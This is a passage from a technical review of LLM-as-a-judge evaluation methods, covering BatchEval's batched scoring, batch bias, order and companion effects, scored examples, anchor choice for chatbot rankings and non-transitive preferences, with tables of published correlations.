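This calculation assumes that mixed-quality batches distort scores as much as random ones do, but the argument for the rule is that they distort scores less. If the context error in mixed batches has variance σm², the average error has an expected square of (σc² + 16σm²)/25. This is smaller than the random rule's 5σc²/25 only if σm² is less than a quarter of σc², which means the typical context error in a mixed batch is less than half as large as in a random one. In that case, the rule would do better than the random rule even if the ranking were completely settled.

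How quickly the ranking settles depends partly on which scores the user sorts by. Yuan and colleagues describe sorting by the previous round's scores, but their pseudocode passes the scores from all rounds so far to the redrawing step. One round's scores are noisy, and when many items have close scores, a small change can move an item several places and into another batch. An average over all rounds changes less with each new score, so an item is more likely to share a batch with the same items again. The paper doesn't report how many different items each item shared a batch with.

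An implementation can avoid the problem by shuffling each band before dealing out its items. A batch of ranks 1, 4 and 7 might then be followed in the next round by one of ranks 2, 4 and 9, and every batch would still contain one item from each band. With nine items there are 36 such arrangements, but the published rule always picks the same one. The user can also plan the batches in advance so that the same items rarely appear together again. It also makes sense to shuffle the items within each prompt, because a program may otherwise list them from best to worst every time and tie an item's position to its earlier scores.

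### Results with the 2023 models

Yuan and colleagues developed the method on Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies that people had rated on five criteria, including coherence and naturalness. The judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The main baseline was Chiang and Lee's method, in which the judge analyses and then rates one item at a time. The baseline averaged 20 generations for each item, while BatchEval averaged five. The correlations in this table are averages over the five criteria:

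| Method | Pearson correlation with people | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| One item at a time | 0.682 | $0.0686 |
| One item at a time, with exemplars | 0.700 | $0.0856 |
| Batches, similar quality | 0.671 | $0.0537 |
| Batches, random | 0.731 | $0.0528 |
| Batches, mixed quality | 0.752 | $0.0529 |
| Batches, mixed quality, whole-number scores | 0.739 | $0.0526 |

The similar-quality result may be the most informative, because that version did slightly worse than judging one item at a time even though it has companions, new batches, decimal scores and analysis before scoring. Companions evidently help only if they give the judge a fair idea of the range of quality. Random batches usually do this well enough, and they account for 4.9 of the 7.0 points the full method gained over the plain baseline. Choosing the mix deliberately added the other 2.1. The paper gives no margin of error for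 these differences, so the advantage of the mixed-quality rule over plain shuffling is less certain than the failure of the similar-quality rule.

Changing when the judge gave its scores had about as large an effect. The correlation fell to 0.728 when the judge analysed and scored each item in turn, and to 0.734 when it analysed all the items, ranked them and then scored them. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the judge was relying too heavily on its own ranking. When they deleted the rankings and scores from its responses and asked it to score again using the remaining analyses, the correlation returned to 0.751.

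The method also beat one-at-a-time judging on the other three benchmarks:

- On FED, a set of 125 dialogues, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.703 to 0.750.
- On HANNA, a set of short stories, it rose from 0.529 to 0.589.
- On QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent with news articles, the reported average rose from 0.599 for the best baseline to 0.682. The two subset figures for BatchEval, 0.785 and 0.618, actually average about 0.70, so at least one of the printed numbers is wrong.

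On FED, the gains were smaller with other judges, at 3.3 points with Llama-2-70b and 1.0 point with GPT-3.5-turbo. Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 6.5 points over the best existing method across the four benchmarks. That average matches the gaps to the best baselines without exemplars. Against the exemplar baseline, the gain on Topical-Chat was 5.2 points instead of 7.0.

The average cost was 64% of the baseline's, but the saving comes from generating fewer scores. On Topical-Chat, one batched score cost about $0.0106 and one baseline score about $0.0034. The baseline's prompt never changed, so the user paid for it once and drew 20 responses from it. Redrawing the batch creates a new prompt, which the user has to pay for in every round. A baseline with only five generations would also have cost less than one with 20, but the paper doesn't report how well it would have done.

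On FED, Yuan and colleagues tried batches of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and accuracy generally rose and then declined as the batches grew. The decline began slightly later for the five-round average than for a single round. They suggest that large batches make each round less accurate but let the judge see each sample alongside a wider variety of others, so averaging the rounds can recover some of the lost accuracy. They settled on ten as a size that worked well across tasks, but the smaller Llama-2-13b benefited only from batches of two or three.

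Batched scoring was also more robust to damaged texts. When the researchers replaced 5% of the words with synonyms and deleted another 5%, the baseline's Pearson correlation dropped from 0.703 to 0.594, while BatchEval's went from 0.750 to 0.747. This is probably because the damage affected every item in a batch, so comparisons between the items changed little. A judge scoring each text alone may have given it a lower score for the missing words.

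### Batch bias

To explain why the mixed-quality rule did best, Yuan and colleagues measured how far the judge shifted the scores of a whole batch up or down. For a batch *B*, let *s*ᵢᴮ be the score that item *i* received in that batch and *s̄*ᵢ its average over all rounds. The batch bias is

Bias(*B*) = |Σ *s*ᵢᴮ − Σ *s̄*ᵢ| / |*B*|

where both sums run over the items in the batch and |*B*| is their number. If three summaries get 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 in one batch and have five-round averages of 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, the sums are 10.5 and 9.6, and the batch bias is 0.3. The judge was about a third of a point more generous than usual in that batch.

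The rules with lower average batch bias also had higher correlations with human scores. This fits the idea that a batch covering the whole range of quality is a more stable standard, although three rules can only suggest a pattern. *BatchEval*'s successors model the shift in other ways. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), for example, treats it as a random effect that all ratings in a batch share.

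The measure has a serious limitation because it compares the judge's scores with the judge's own average, not with human scores. If the user kept the same batches in every round, each item's average would come entirely from one batch. The measured batch bias would then be close to zero even if every score in that batch were a full point too high.

The mixed-quality rule has a milder version of this problem whenever companions return. Suppose a batch raises its members' scores by 0.5 in rounds 2 to 5 but does not shift them on average in round 1. The five-round averages are then 0.4 too high, which leaves a measured bias of only 0.1 in the later rounds. Some of the rule's low batch bias could therefore come from repeated companions instead of fairer ones.

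Batch bias also misses errors that cancel within a batch. If one summary scores half a point too high because its neighbour is weak, and the neighbour scores half a point too low, the total doesn't change. Measuring how much the other items in a batch distort individual scores requires comparing each item's scores across different batches.

### What produced the gain

BatchEval differs from the baseline in several ways at once, since it adds companions, redraws them, allows decimals, uses a different prompt and averages five scores instead of 20. Yuan and colleagues tested variants that rule out some explanations for the difference in results. With whole-number scores, the method still reached 0.739, so decimals account for only a small part of the difference. In the batch-size experiment, a batch of one is a criterion-only prompt in BatchEval's own format. Accuracy rose considerably as batches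 grew from that size, which suggests that companions helped on FED whatever the other changes contributed.

None of the reported variants keeps the same companions in every round. Yuan and colleagues say they tried a fixed random division in preliminary experiments and it didn't work well, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. They give no figures for it, so it's unclear how much having companions contributed to the 0.731 for random batches and how much changing them did.

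BatchEval's analysis points to both the variety between rounds and the choice of companions within each batch. It compares the errors and the spread of the scores using the error-minus-variance identity from the previous section. BatchEval's individual scores were more accurate than the baseline's, and they also varied more between rounds. Greater variety helps only when scores are averaged, so it can't explain why individual scores improved. Seeing suitable companions must also have helped in each round.

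Some of the variety probably didn't help, because it came from batch-wide shifts that the companions caused. The similar-quality rule had the largest shifts and the lowest correlation. If variety alone were enough, this rule should have had an advantage.

Yuan and colleagues also examined Llama-2-70b's attention weights while it scored a batch of three. These weights indicate how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text when it writes the next token. As it wrote the scores, the model drew on its analyses and the scores it had already given to other items. This is consistent with comparison between items, but a judge could attend to other items this way and still become less accurate, so the correlations with human scores remain the better evidence of accuracy.

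### Tests on later models

All of these scores come from models released in 2023, and an independent test on a later one found less benefit. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, applied BatchEval with its published settings to three programming tasks. The judge was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and two human evaluators scored each of 150 responses per task. Wang and colleagues compared the method with a single pass at temperature 0 and with G-Eval, a method that has the judge write its own evaluation steps and then averages 20 scores for each item, with no companions. The Pearson correlations with human scores were:

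| Task | Single pass | G-Eval, 20 scores | BatchEval, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Summarising code | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

BatchEval came first only on code translation, and its lead of about two points could be chance with 150 responses. On code writing it gained six points over the single pass, but G-Eval gained just as much without showing the judge any other items. When the judge had to choose between two responses, the two methods also performed similarly on code translation, where BatchEval raised accuracy from 57.3% to 65.3% and G-Eval raised it to 64.7%. Most of the improvement in these tests could therefore have come from repeated scoring and a different prompt. Wang and colleagues call the gains marginal and consider a single pass with a strong model a reasonable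 choice.

Code summaries show how a judge can miss a fault that is common in the pool. Many of the models that wrote the summaries explained the code step by step, whereas the human evaluators wanted a short description of what it did. In one single-pass example, GPT-4o gave a long-winded summary 5 out of 5, while people gave it 2.75. If most of the other summaries in the batch are also long-winded, comparing them is unlikely to reveal the fault, and redrawing from the same pool doesn't help.

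Larger differences appear in machine translation. *BatchGEMBA* (2025) scored several translations in one prompt, mainly to save tokens. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.613 for single translations to 0.340 for batches of two, and to almost zero for batches of 16. With GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.455 to 0.342 for batches of two and then stayed fairly stable. Yuan and colleagues had expected larger batches to become more useful as models learned to handle longer prompts, but GPT-4o, a newer model than theirs, did worse with just two items. The task may explain some of this, because finding errors in a translation requires close attention to one sentence and its source, and translations of other sentences offer little to compare it with.

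Studies of newer models have tested a related kind of batching, in which the judge checks one piece of work against several criteria in the same call. Because the judge sees no other pieces of work, these studies show only the effect of asking for several judgments at once. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that on programming work, compared with one criterion per call, Kimi K2.6 scored 20.0 points lower with two and GLM-5.1 scored 35.4 points lower with five. On research reports the losses were at most 6.5 points, and one model improved slightly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also found lower accuracy in seven of eight settings, with the larger of its two judges generally less affected.

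Companions may still help, but a batch is worthwhile only if they help enough to outweigh these losses. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) tests whether changing the companions adds any further benefit by comparing redrawn batches with fixed ones.

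## Separating the effect of order from the effect of companions

Redrawing the batches gives summary 17 new companions and a new place in the prompt. Reshuffling the order within each batch changes only its place, so an experiment that compares the two methods can show how much of the gain comes from new companions and how much from a new place.

The error model needs one more division to describe this. Let the context error *c* be *g* + *o*, where *g* is the average shift that an item's companions cause over all possible orders of the batch, and *o* is the further shift from the order in a particular round. Their variances, σg² and σo², add up to the σc² of the earlier formulas. Shuffling a fixed batch averages out only *o* and the call noise, so the expected squared error after *N* rounds is

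*b*² + σg² + (σo² + σe²)/*N*

Compared with repeating the same prompt, shuffling reduces the variance by σo²(1 − 1/*N*), and redrawing reduces it by a further σg²(1 − 1/*N*). Some effects depend on order and companions together, such as a strong summary coming directly before summary 17. Because *g* is an average over orders, these effects are part of *o*, and shuffling alone averages them out.

### Methods that change only the order

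Researchers first tried shuffling the list. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced permutation self-consistency, in which the model ranks the same list up to 20 times in different orders and the user takes the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with all the others. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the improvement that 20 gave, and raising the temperature had little effect.

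*BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck et al., 2024) did the same for yes-or-no questions, reordering a fixed batch and taking a majority vote. At temperature 0, GPT-4 answered 90.6% of 320 questions correctly one at a time. In batches of 64, it answered 72.8% correctly with one vote and 86.3% with nine differently ordered votes. In batches of 32, nine votes reached 90.9%, one more correct answer than one at a time. Changing the order alone recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to batching, but neither study tested whether new companions would have helped further.

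### Fixed, shuffled and redrawn batches

Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, tested all three arrangements. Their judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro, which scored search passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a query. Two of the datasets are public, one on web search and one on Covid-19 research, and the other consists of 100 legal queries over a company's private documents. For each query, a search system first supplied 30 or 90 passages, ranked by its own estimate of relevance. The judge then gave each passage between 1 and 15 scores at temperature 1, which the researchers averaged. The conditions were:

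- **One at a time.** Each prompt contains a single passage.
- **Fixed batches, fixed order.** The search results are in three consecutive batches, and every round repeats the same prompts.
- **Fixed batches, shuffled order.** The same three batches return in every round, each in a new order.
- **Redrawn batches.** Before every round, the researchers shuffle the whole list and cut it into three.
- **One batch.** A single prompt contains all the passages, either in search order or shuffled.

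A batch therefore had 30 passages when there were 90 in total, and 10 when there were 30.

The paper uses two measures of quality. NDCG@10 adds up the relevance of the ten highest-ranked passages, giving less weight to lower places, and divides the total by that of the best possible ranking. AUC-PR measures how well the scores separate relevant from irrelevant passages. It averages the share of accepted passages that are relevant as the score threshold falls and more of the relevant passages are found. Both appear here as percentages.

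The main example is GPT-4o on legal search with 90 passages. Going from 1 score to 15 raised NDCG@10 from 44.9 to 46.8 when GPT-4o judged passages one at a time, and from 43.8 to 51.3 when it judged them in redrawn batches. When the batches kept the same passages, NDCG@10 reached 50.6 with shuffled order and 47.1 with fixed order. In this example, new companions added only 0.7 points beyond shuffling.

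Redrawn batches also needed only 45 calls per query, instead of 1,350, to score each passage 15 times. They save much less text, because the judge still reads every passage 15 times and only the instructions and query are repeated less often.

### How much each change contributed

The next table shows NDCG@10 averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. These averages and the differences below are calculated from the published tables.

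| Condition | 90 passages, 1 score | 90 passages, 15 scores | 30 passages, 1 score | 30 passages, 15 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 63.2 | 65.3 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Fixed batches, fixed order | 62.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 | 62.2 |
| Fixed batches, shuffled order | 60.7 | 67.0 | 60.8 | 64.3 |
| Redrawn batches | 61.8 | 68.4 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| One batch, fixed order | 59.0 | 63.0 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
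| One batch, shuffled order | 47.9 | 60.3 | 59.6 | 64.5 |

With 90 passages and 15 scores, shuffling the order within fixed batches added 3.1 points, and redrawing the batches added another 1.4. With 30 passages, the figures were 2.1 and 1.1. About two thirds of the combined gain therefore came from changing the order.

After 15 scores, the three fixed batches in fixed order did slightly worse than judging one passage at a time, and they did better only when the order varied. But a single batch of all 30 passages did slightly better than judging one at a time even in fixed order, at 63.3 compared with 62.6.

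Shuffling also helped more consistently than redrawing. With 90 passages, shuffling improved all nine combinations of model and dataset, while redrawing improved seven. The average gain from redrawing was about two points for the web and legal datasets but less than 0.1 for Covid-19. Measured by AUC-PR, redrawing accounts for an even smaller share of the improvement. With 90 passages, shuffling added about 3.6 points and redrawing about 0.6, and with 30 passages the gains were about 4.6 and 1.6. The tables give no margins of error, and the nine combinations are not independent tests because they reuse the same three models and three datasets, so a difference of about one point could be partly chance.

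The best batched method, redrawing the batches, didn't always beat judging passages one at a time. On legal search with 90 passages, Claude Sonnet 3 scored 43.5 with one-at-a-time judging and 41.3 with redrawn batches, both after 15 scores.

### Redrawing also changed the mix of quality

The fixed batches followed the search ranking, so with 90 passages the three batches held results 1 to 30, 31 to 60, and 61 to 90. Redrawing the batches gave each passage new companions every round, but it also made each batch more varied. *BatchEval* had found that batches of similar quality did worse than mixed ones. The 1.4 points may therefore come partly from more varied batches, as well as from changing companions between rounds.

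The single-score results offer a partial check because, with only one score per passage, nothing changes between rounds, and fixed shuffled batches and redrawn batches differ only in their mix of quality. With 90 passages, the mixed batches were already 1.1 points ahead after one score, nearly as much as the 1.4 after 15. This suggests that the mix accounts for much of the advantage. With 30 passages, however, the mixed batches were 0.1 points behind after one score and 1.1 ahead after 15, as one would expect if the changing companions were responsible.

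Korikov and colleagues had no condition that separates the effect of order from the effect of companions. They would have needed to divide the passages into batches at random, keep the same batches in every round, and shuffle the order within each batch. Comparing that condition with batches redrawn each round would isolate the effect of new companions, because both would mix strong and weak passages.

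### Why position matters so much

In batches of 90, the judges became much worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones towards the end of the prompt. GPT-4o also did worse in the middle. In batches of 30, the judges' ability to tell them apart was fairly even throughout the prompt.

This explains the poor results for one large batch. In search order, the most promising passages come first, where the judge works best. Shuffling moves many of them to positions where the judge can hardly distinguish them from the rest. After one shuffled round with all 90 passages, the average NDCG@10 was 47.9, slightly below the 49.1 of the original search ranking.

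Averaging over shuffled rounds undoes some of the damage. Suppose a judge can recognise relevant passages only in the first third of a batch. A relevant passage then has a two-thirds chance of falling outside that third in any one round. The chance that it falls outside every time is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, over five rounds and about 0.2% over 15. But most of its scores will still be uninformative and will dilute the useful ones. Fifteen shuffled rounds with one batch of 90 reached 60.3, well below the 67.0 for three shuffled batches of 30.

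With fixed batches in a fixed order, scores could jump at the start of each batch and then decline, making the average score rise and fall in a cycle down the search results. The passage ranked 31st, first in its batch, could gain an advantage over the passage ranked 30th, last in the previous batch. Averaging across rounds could not remove the jump because every round used the same arrangement.

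The batch size at which such problems begin depends on the task. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models with 1 to 64 questions per prompt. Accuracy stayed close to the single-question level for batches below about 16 when the models sorted news articles by topic, but only below about 8 when they solved mathematics problems.

Newer models still show position effects. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels was more common. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order, and models generally did best when the texts with the majority label came first. Order effects were still visible with only 100 texts. In 72% of the 222 wrong answers whose reasoning the researchers examined, the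 model mainly discussed texts near the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. A judge that must score every item can't skip items so openly, but it may still process the later ones less thoroughly.

Small judges may also become more lenient in some positions than in others. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that when a 3-billion-parameter judge checked many criteria in one prompt, it approved more of them at every position, but the increase was largest in the early and middle positions. Unlike a uniform increase, an uneven one can change a ranking, because it favours whatever is in the more lenient positions.

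### When the order contains information

Shuffling can also remove something useful. If the passages arrive in search order, their positions are a hint about their quality, and a judge may use it. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, measured this with decision models, the class of models to which Jev belongs. Each model received up to 100 search results in one prompt and returned a probability that each was the most relevant. The next table gives NDCG@10 on a set of scientific claims, for which the search ranking alone scores 67.9:

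| Model | Search order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Decision 1 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.7 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 52.5 | 18.0 |

Drex Max v1.1 scored 79.3 on the same set when it judged one passage at a time, so it could recognise relevant passages, but not in a long list. Shuffling made no difference to Perplexity Decider v1.2 on a set of biology questions where the search ranking is poor, which supports the idea that the model had been relying on the search order when that order was informative.

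The 3.1 points that Korikov and colleagues' judges gained from shuffling are therefore probably a net gain. With 90 passages and a single score, shuffling within the fixed batches lowered NDCG@10 from 62.0 to 60.7, perhaps because it removed the hint. Averaging over many orders then more than made up for this loss. The 100 news summaries have no earlier ranking to preserve, so the user loses nothing by shuffling them.

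The judges failed badly when they ranked shuffled passages without scoring them. For GPT-4o on legal search with 30 passages, NDCG@10 was 46.2 in search order and 13.9 after shuffling, far below the search system's own 37.2. Combining fifteen shuffled rankings still gave 13.9. Korikov and colleagues found that the models often returned the same sequence of positions whatever the passages were, for example the third, then the twelfth, then the thirteenth. Combining such rankings can't help because they don't depend on the passages' content.

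This seems to conflict with the results of Tang and colleagues, where rankings of shuffled lists did contain useful information. When GPT-4 ranked 20 search results, combining its rankings from 20 shuffled orders raised NDCG@10 from 60.9 to 64.9 on one dataset and from 57.8 to 62.5 on another. The later failure may come from the prompt, since the same three judges could handle 30 shuffled passages when they had to score each one. Comparing a few rankings of the same items in different orders would reveal the problem before a user pays for more rounds.

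### Averaging over orders or correcting for them

The effect of position on a judge varies from item to item, so a user cannot remove it by subtracting a fixed amount. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, had three models compare pairs of texts 12 times in each order. Within a single dataset, a model favoured the earlier text in some pairs and the later text in others.

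In every dataset, at least 93% of pairs got the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. A user who repeated only that order would see complete agreement and might take it for certainty, even if the other order gave a different answer. Vardasbi and colleagues ran both orders and repeated them only while the vote was tied. This took 81% fewer calls on average than collecting 24 votes for every pair, with about the same accuracy.

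*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) also found that two corrections had little effect on order sensitivity, which appeared in all ten decision models it tested. One correction estimated a model's general preference for each position and divided it out, and the other adjusted the model's confidence position by position.

They also report that the problem grows with the number of options. With 4 options, the number of questions OpenAI's decision model got right in every tested order was 97.8% of the number it got right in an average order. With 151 options, it was 44.2%. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options. If a model had an independent 99% chance of being right in each order, it would be right in all 4 orders 96% of the time but in all 151 orders only 22% of the time.

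A change to the model called tree attention can remove the effect of order completely. It lets the model read each option with the question but without seeing the other options. Models trained this way were as accurate on average as the ordinary version, so reading the options together seems to have added little for multiple-choice questions and similar tasks. Companions may matter more in scoring summaries, because they can help the judge decide what counts as a 3 or a 4.

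### More varied sampling as an explanation

Korikov and colleagues conjecture that batching helps because longer and more varied prompts make the model's samples more diverse. They don't measure the error correlation between rounds, so they can't show that the errors became less alike.

If a longer prompt were enough, fixed batches in fixed order should have gained more from repetition than single passages. Going from 1 score to 15 raised average NDCG@10 with 90 passages by 1.9 points for fixed batches, versus 2.1 for single passages. But fixed batches did gain more on AUC-PR, by about 11.9 points versus 7.8, so the conjecture can't be dismissed. A simpler explanation for the larger gains from shuffling is that position errors differ between rounds and partly cancel. The experiment already has relevance labels and 15 scores per passage. These are enough to calculate ρ for each condition and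 compare the two explanations directly.

*RE-PRESENT* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied order and alternatives separately in a different task. Groups of five models answered multiple-choice questions, and when too few agreed, the researchers asked again in two ways. One version reversed the order of the options, and the other kept only the two leading options in their original relative order. For a group of smaller models, the reversed version raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and the two-option version by 0.6. For a group of larger models, the gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points.

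Using both versions added 1.2 and 0.8 points in the two groups, while sampling more answers to the unchanged question added about 0.5 in each at a slightly higher cost. Changing the prompt therefore helped more than repeating it. However, the two-option version doesn't isolate the effect of new companions, because removing the other options also makes the question easier.

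## Varying examples, anchors and opponents

When a judge scores one summary at a time, there are no other summaries to reshuffle, but the user can still change what the judge compares it with. Each round can show a different scored example or pair the summary with a different opponent. The more the results vary with the choice of example or opponent, the more context error this rotation can remove.

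### Scored examples

A scored example helps the judge decide how strictly to apply the scale. Using the same example in every round shifts all five scores alike, as a fixed batch does. If the examples vary, their shifts can partly cancel.

Lail and Markham tried adding a scored example to the prompt for their four-answer questions. For each question, they picked another question at random, had the judge score one of its answers once, and put that question, answer and score into the prompt. The judge then scored all four candidates with the same example. With one call per candidate, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.4% with a good answer as the example and to 73.8% with a poor one. With the mean of eight calls, the poor example made almost no difference. Accuracy was 81.7% with it and 81.5% without an example.

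Each candidate's eight scores came from a single request, so all eight used the same example. The experiment therefore did not test whether rotating examples would help. Lail and Markham suggest that averaging had already removed the noise that the example reduced.

Their test also can't detect one likely effect of an example, an equal drop in all four scores, because the same candidate still wins. For the same reason, a user who rotates examples to rank summaries should change the example between rounds but use the same example for every summary within a round. Otherwise a summary may rank lower only because it was scored with a harsher example.

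Examples can shift scores considerably. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a judge for a financial advice assistant whose scores for unrelated responses changed when they added one example of a 4-point response. In their experiments, they gave five judges an answer to the same question that the scored response addressed, labelled as worth 5 points, and between 35% and 49% of the scores changed. For GPT-4o, about 46% changed, compared with 23% to 25% when they reordered the scale descriptions on the same data. The added answer also supplied facts, so some of these changes may have been corrections.

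### Why one draw of examples misleads

Results can depend heavily on which example the user draws. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had one small model answer questions about videos and another, Llama 3.1 8B, accept or reject each answer by comparing it with the correct one. On the NExT-QA test, the reported accuracy was 55.1% without an example. With one worked example in the prompt, it ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five random draws of the example.

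The average gain over the five draws was 5.9 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8, but anyone who had tried only the luckiest draw would have reported a gain of 16.1 points. The standard error is 3.0 (6.8/√5), and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about −2.6 to 14.3 points, so the data are compatible with examples having no average effect.

However, the 18-point range overstates the effect on the judge. The model that answered the questions also received the examples, so its answers changed too. The paper's "accuracy" is the share of answers that the judge accepted, which rises when the judge becomes more lenient.

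Ahmad and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which the answers stayed fixed and only the judge's examples changed. Each prompt contained four examples with verdicts. Two annotators labelled 200 of the answers, and a language model settled their disagreements. These are the results on NExT-QA, with the last column calculated from the published counts of wrong acceptances and rejections:

| Verdicts in the four examples | Judge accepted | People accepted | Judge agreed with people |
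|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 56.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 59.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most of the examples were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was almost 30 points higher than people's. On a second dataset, it was about 20 points higher. Using mostly rejected examples did not cause a comparable drop, possibly because the judge already leaned towards accepting. Only one set of examples was mostly accepted, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

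If the effect runs in one direction, rotation can't cancel it. Averaging a round that accepts 86% of answers with one that accepts 58% gives 72%, still far above the 56.5% that people accepted. Balancing the verdicts within each prompt is safer, although the two balanced sets still differed by 6.5 points in how often they agreed with people, despite accepting nearly the same share of answers. With 200 answers, some of that difference may be chance.

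Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and spread over at least four draws of examples. This gives a fair estimate of how the judge performs with a typical draw, but improving the verdicts requires combining them for each item across draws, which the study didn't do. Combining them helps only if different examples lead the judge to different mistakes, and the average accuracy over the draws can't show whether they do.

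### Choosing a single anchor

Developers mostly use anchors to rank chatbots. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give every model hundreds of prompts, have a judge compare each answer with one anchor model's answer, and rank the models by how often they win. For each prompt, this requires one comparison per model instead of one per pair of models.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the anchor matters by using each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. It uses Kendall's tau to compare each resulting ranking with the one obtained by judging all pairs of models. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

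With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of 0.818. These values correspond to 5 pairs of models in the wrong order with Gemma and 21 with o3, out of 231. o3 was the worst anchor for all five judges tested. The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model, did poorly as an anchor with three judges but better than average with the other two. On AlpacaEval, though, the worst of 11 anchors was Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, with a tau of 0.600.

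An extreme anchor wastes comparisons. If two models both lose to o3 on a prompt, that result doesn't show which of them is better. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Some of these prompts still helped separate the models because the judge distinguished slight losses from clear ones, but on average two models received different verdicts against o3 on only 45% of prompts. o3 Mini had the highest figure of any anchor, at 61%.

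Comparing closely matched models therefore takes many prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that when one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a standard test needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference reliably. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark has.

Judging all pairs took 173,250 comparisons, compared with 16,500 for one anchor, but brought the ranking hardly any closer to the human one. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The all-pairs ranking had a tau of 0.495 with it, while single-anchor rankings averaged 0.480. A bad anchor reduced agreement a lot, with tau falling to 0.324 for o3, but most of the disagreement with people must have another source, such as the judge's own preferences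 or the choice of prompts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried several anchors at once, adding random ones and recalculating the ranking each time. The ranking from one random anchor had an average tau of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, and each added anchor raised the average and reduced the variation between draws. The average had to reach 1 eventually, because using all 22 models as anchors is the same as judging all pairs. Each new anchor also added comparisons. A better test of rotation would divide a fixed number of comparisons among several anchors and check the ranking against human votes.

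Comparing each of the 100 summaries with several anchors can also measure its quality more precisely. A comparison with one anchor can only produce a win, a loss or a tie, and repeating it usually produces the same verdict. With five anchors that range from poor to excellent, a good summary may beat four and a mediocre one only two.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Ranking by a single anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. A judge can violate this without being careless. Suppose it prefers whichever of two summaries is better on at least two of three qualities, and the summaries rank as follows:

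| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A | B | C |
| Transitions | B | C | A |
| Focus | C | A | B |

A beats B on organisation and focus, B beats C on organisation and transitions, and C beats A on transitions and focus. If B is the anchor, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C, even though C beats A when the judge compares them directly. Using C as the anchor would put B above A, and using A would put C above B.

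Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a circle among 20 models on AlpacaEval. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers once, in a random order, it preferred Qwen1.5-72B to Yi-34B, Yi-34B to Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus to Qwen1.5-72B. When they averaged its judgments over both orders, with two calls per order, no circles remained in its overall preferences between models.

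On individual prompts, violations were more common among models of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 8.5% of prompts for three closely matched models, compared with 4.0% for three models far apart in quality. Most of these cases involved near-ties. When Xu and colleagues counted even the narrowest preference as a win, the figures fell to 2.9% and 0.3%.

Rankings depended on the anchor even without circular preferences. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn, on average a pair of the resulting rankings put only 61% of the models in the same position.

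### Tournaments and the Bradley–Terry model

If every item meets many opponents, no single anchor can decide the ranking. In a round-robin tournament, the judge compares every pair. The user then has to turn the results into one score per item, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each item *i* a strength *β*ᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*β*ᵢ) / (exp(*β*ᵢ) + exp(*β*ⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ))

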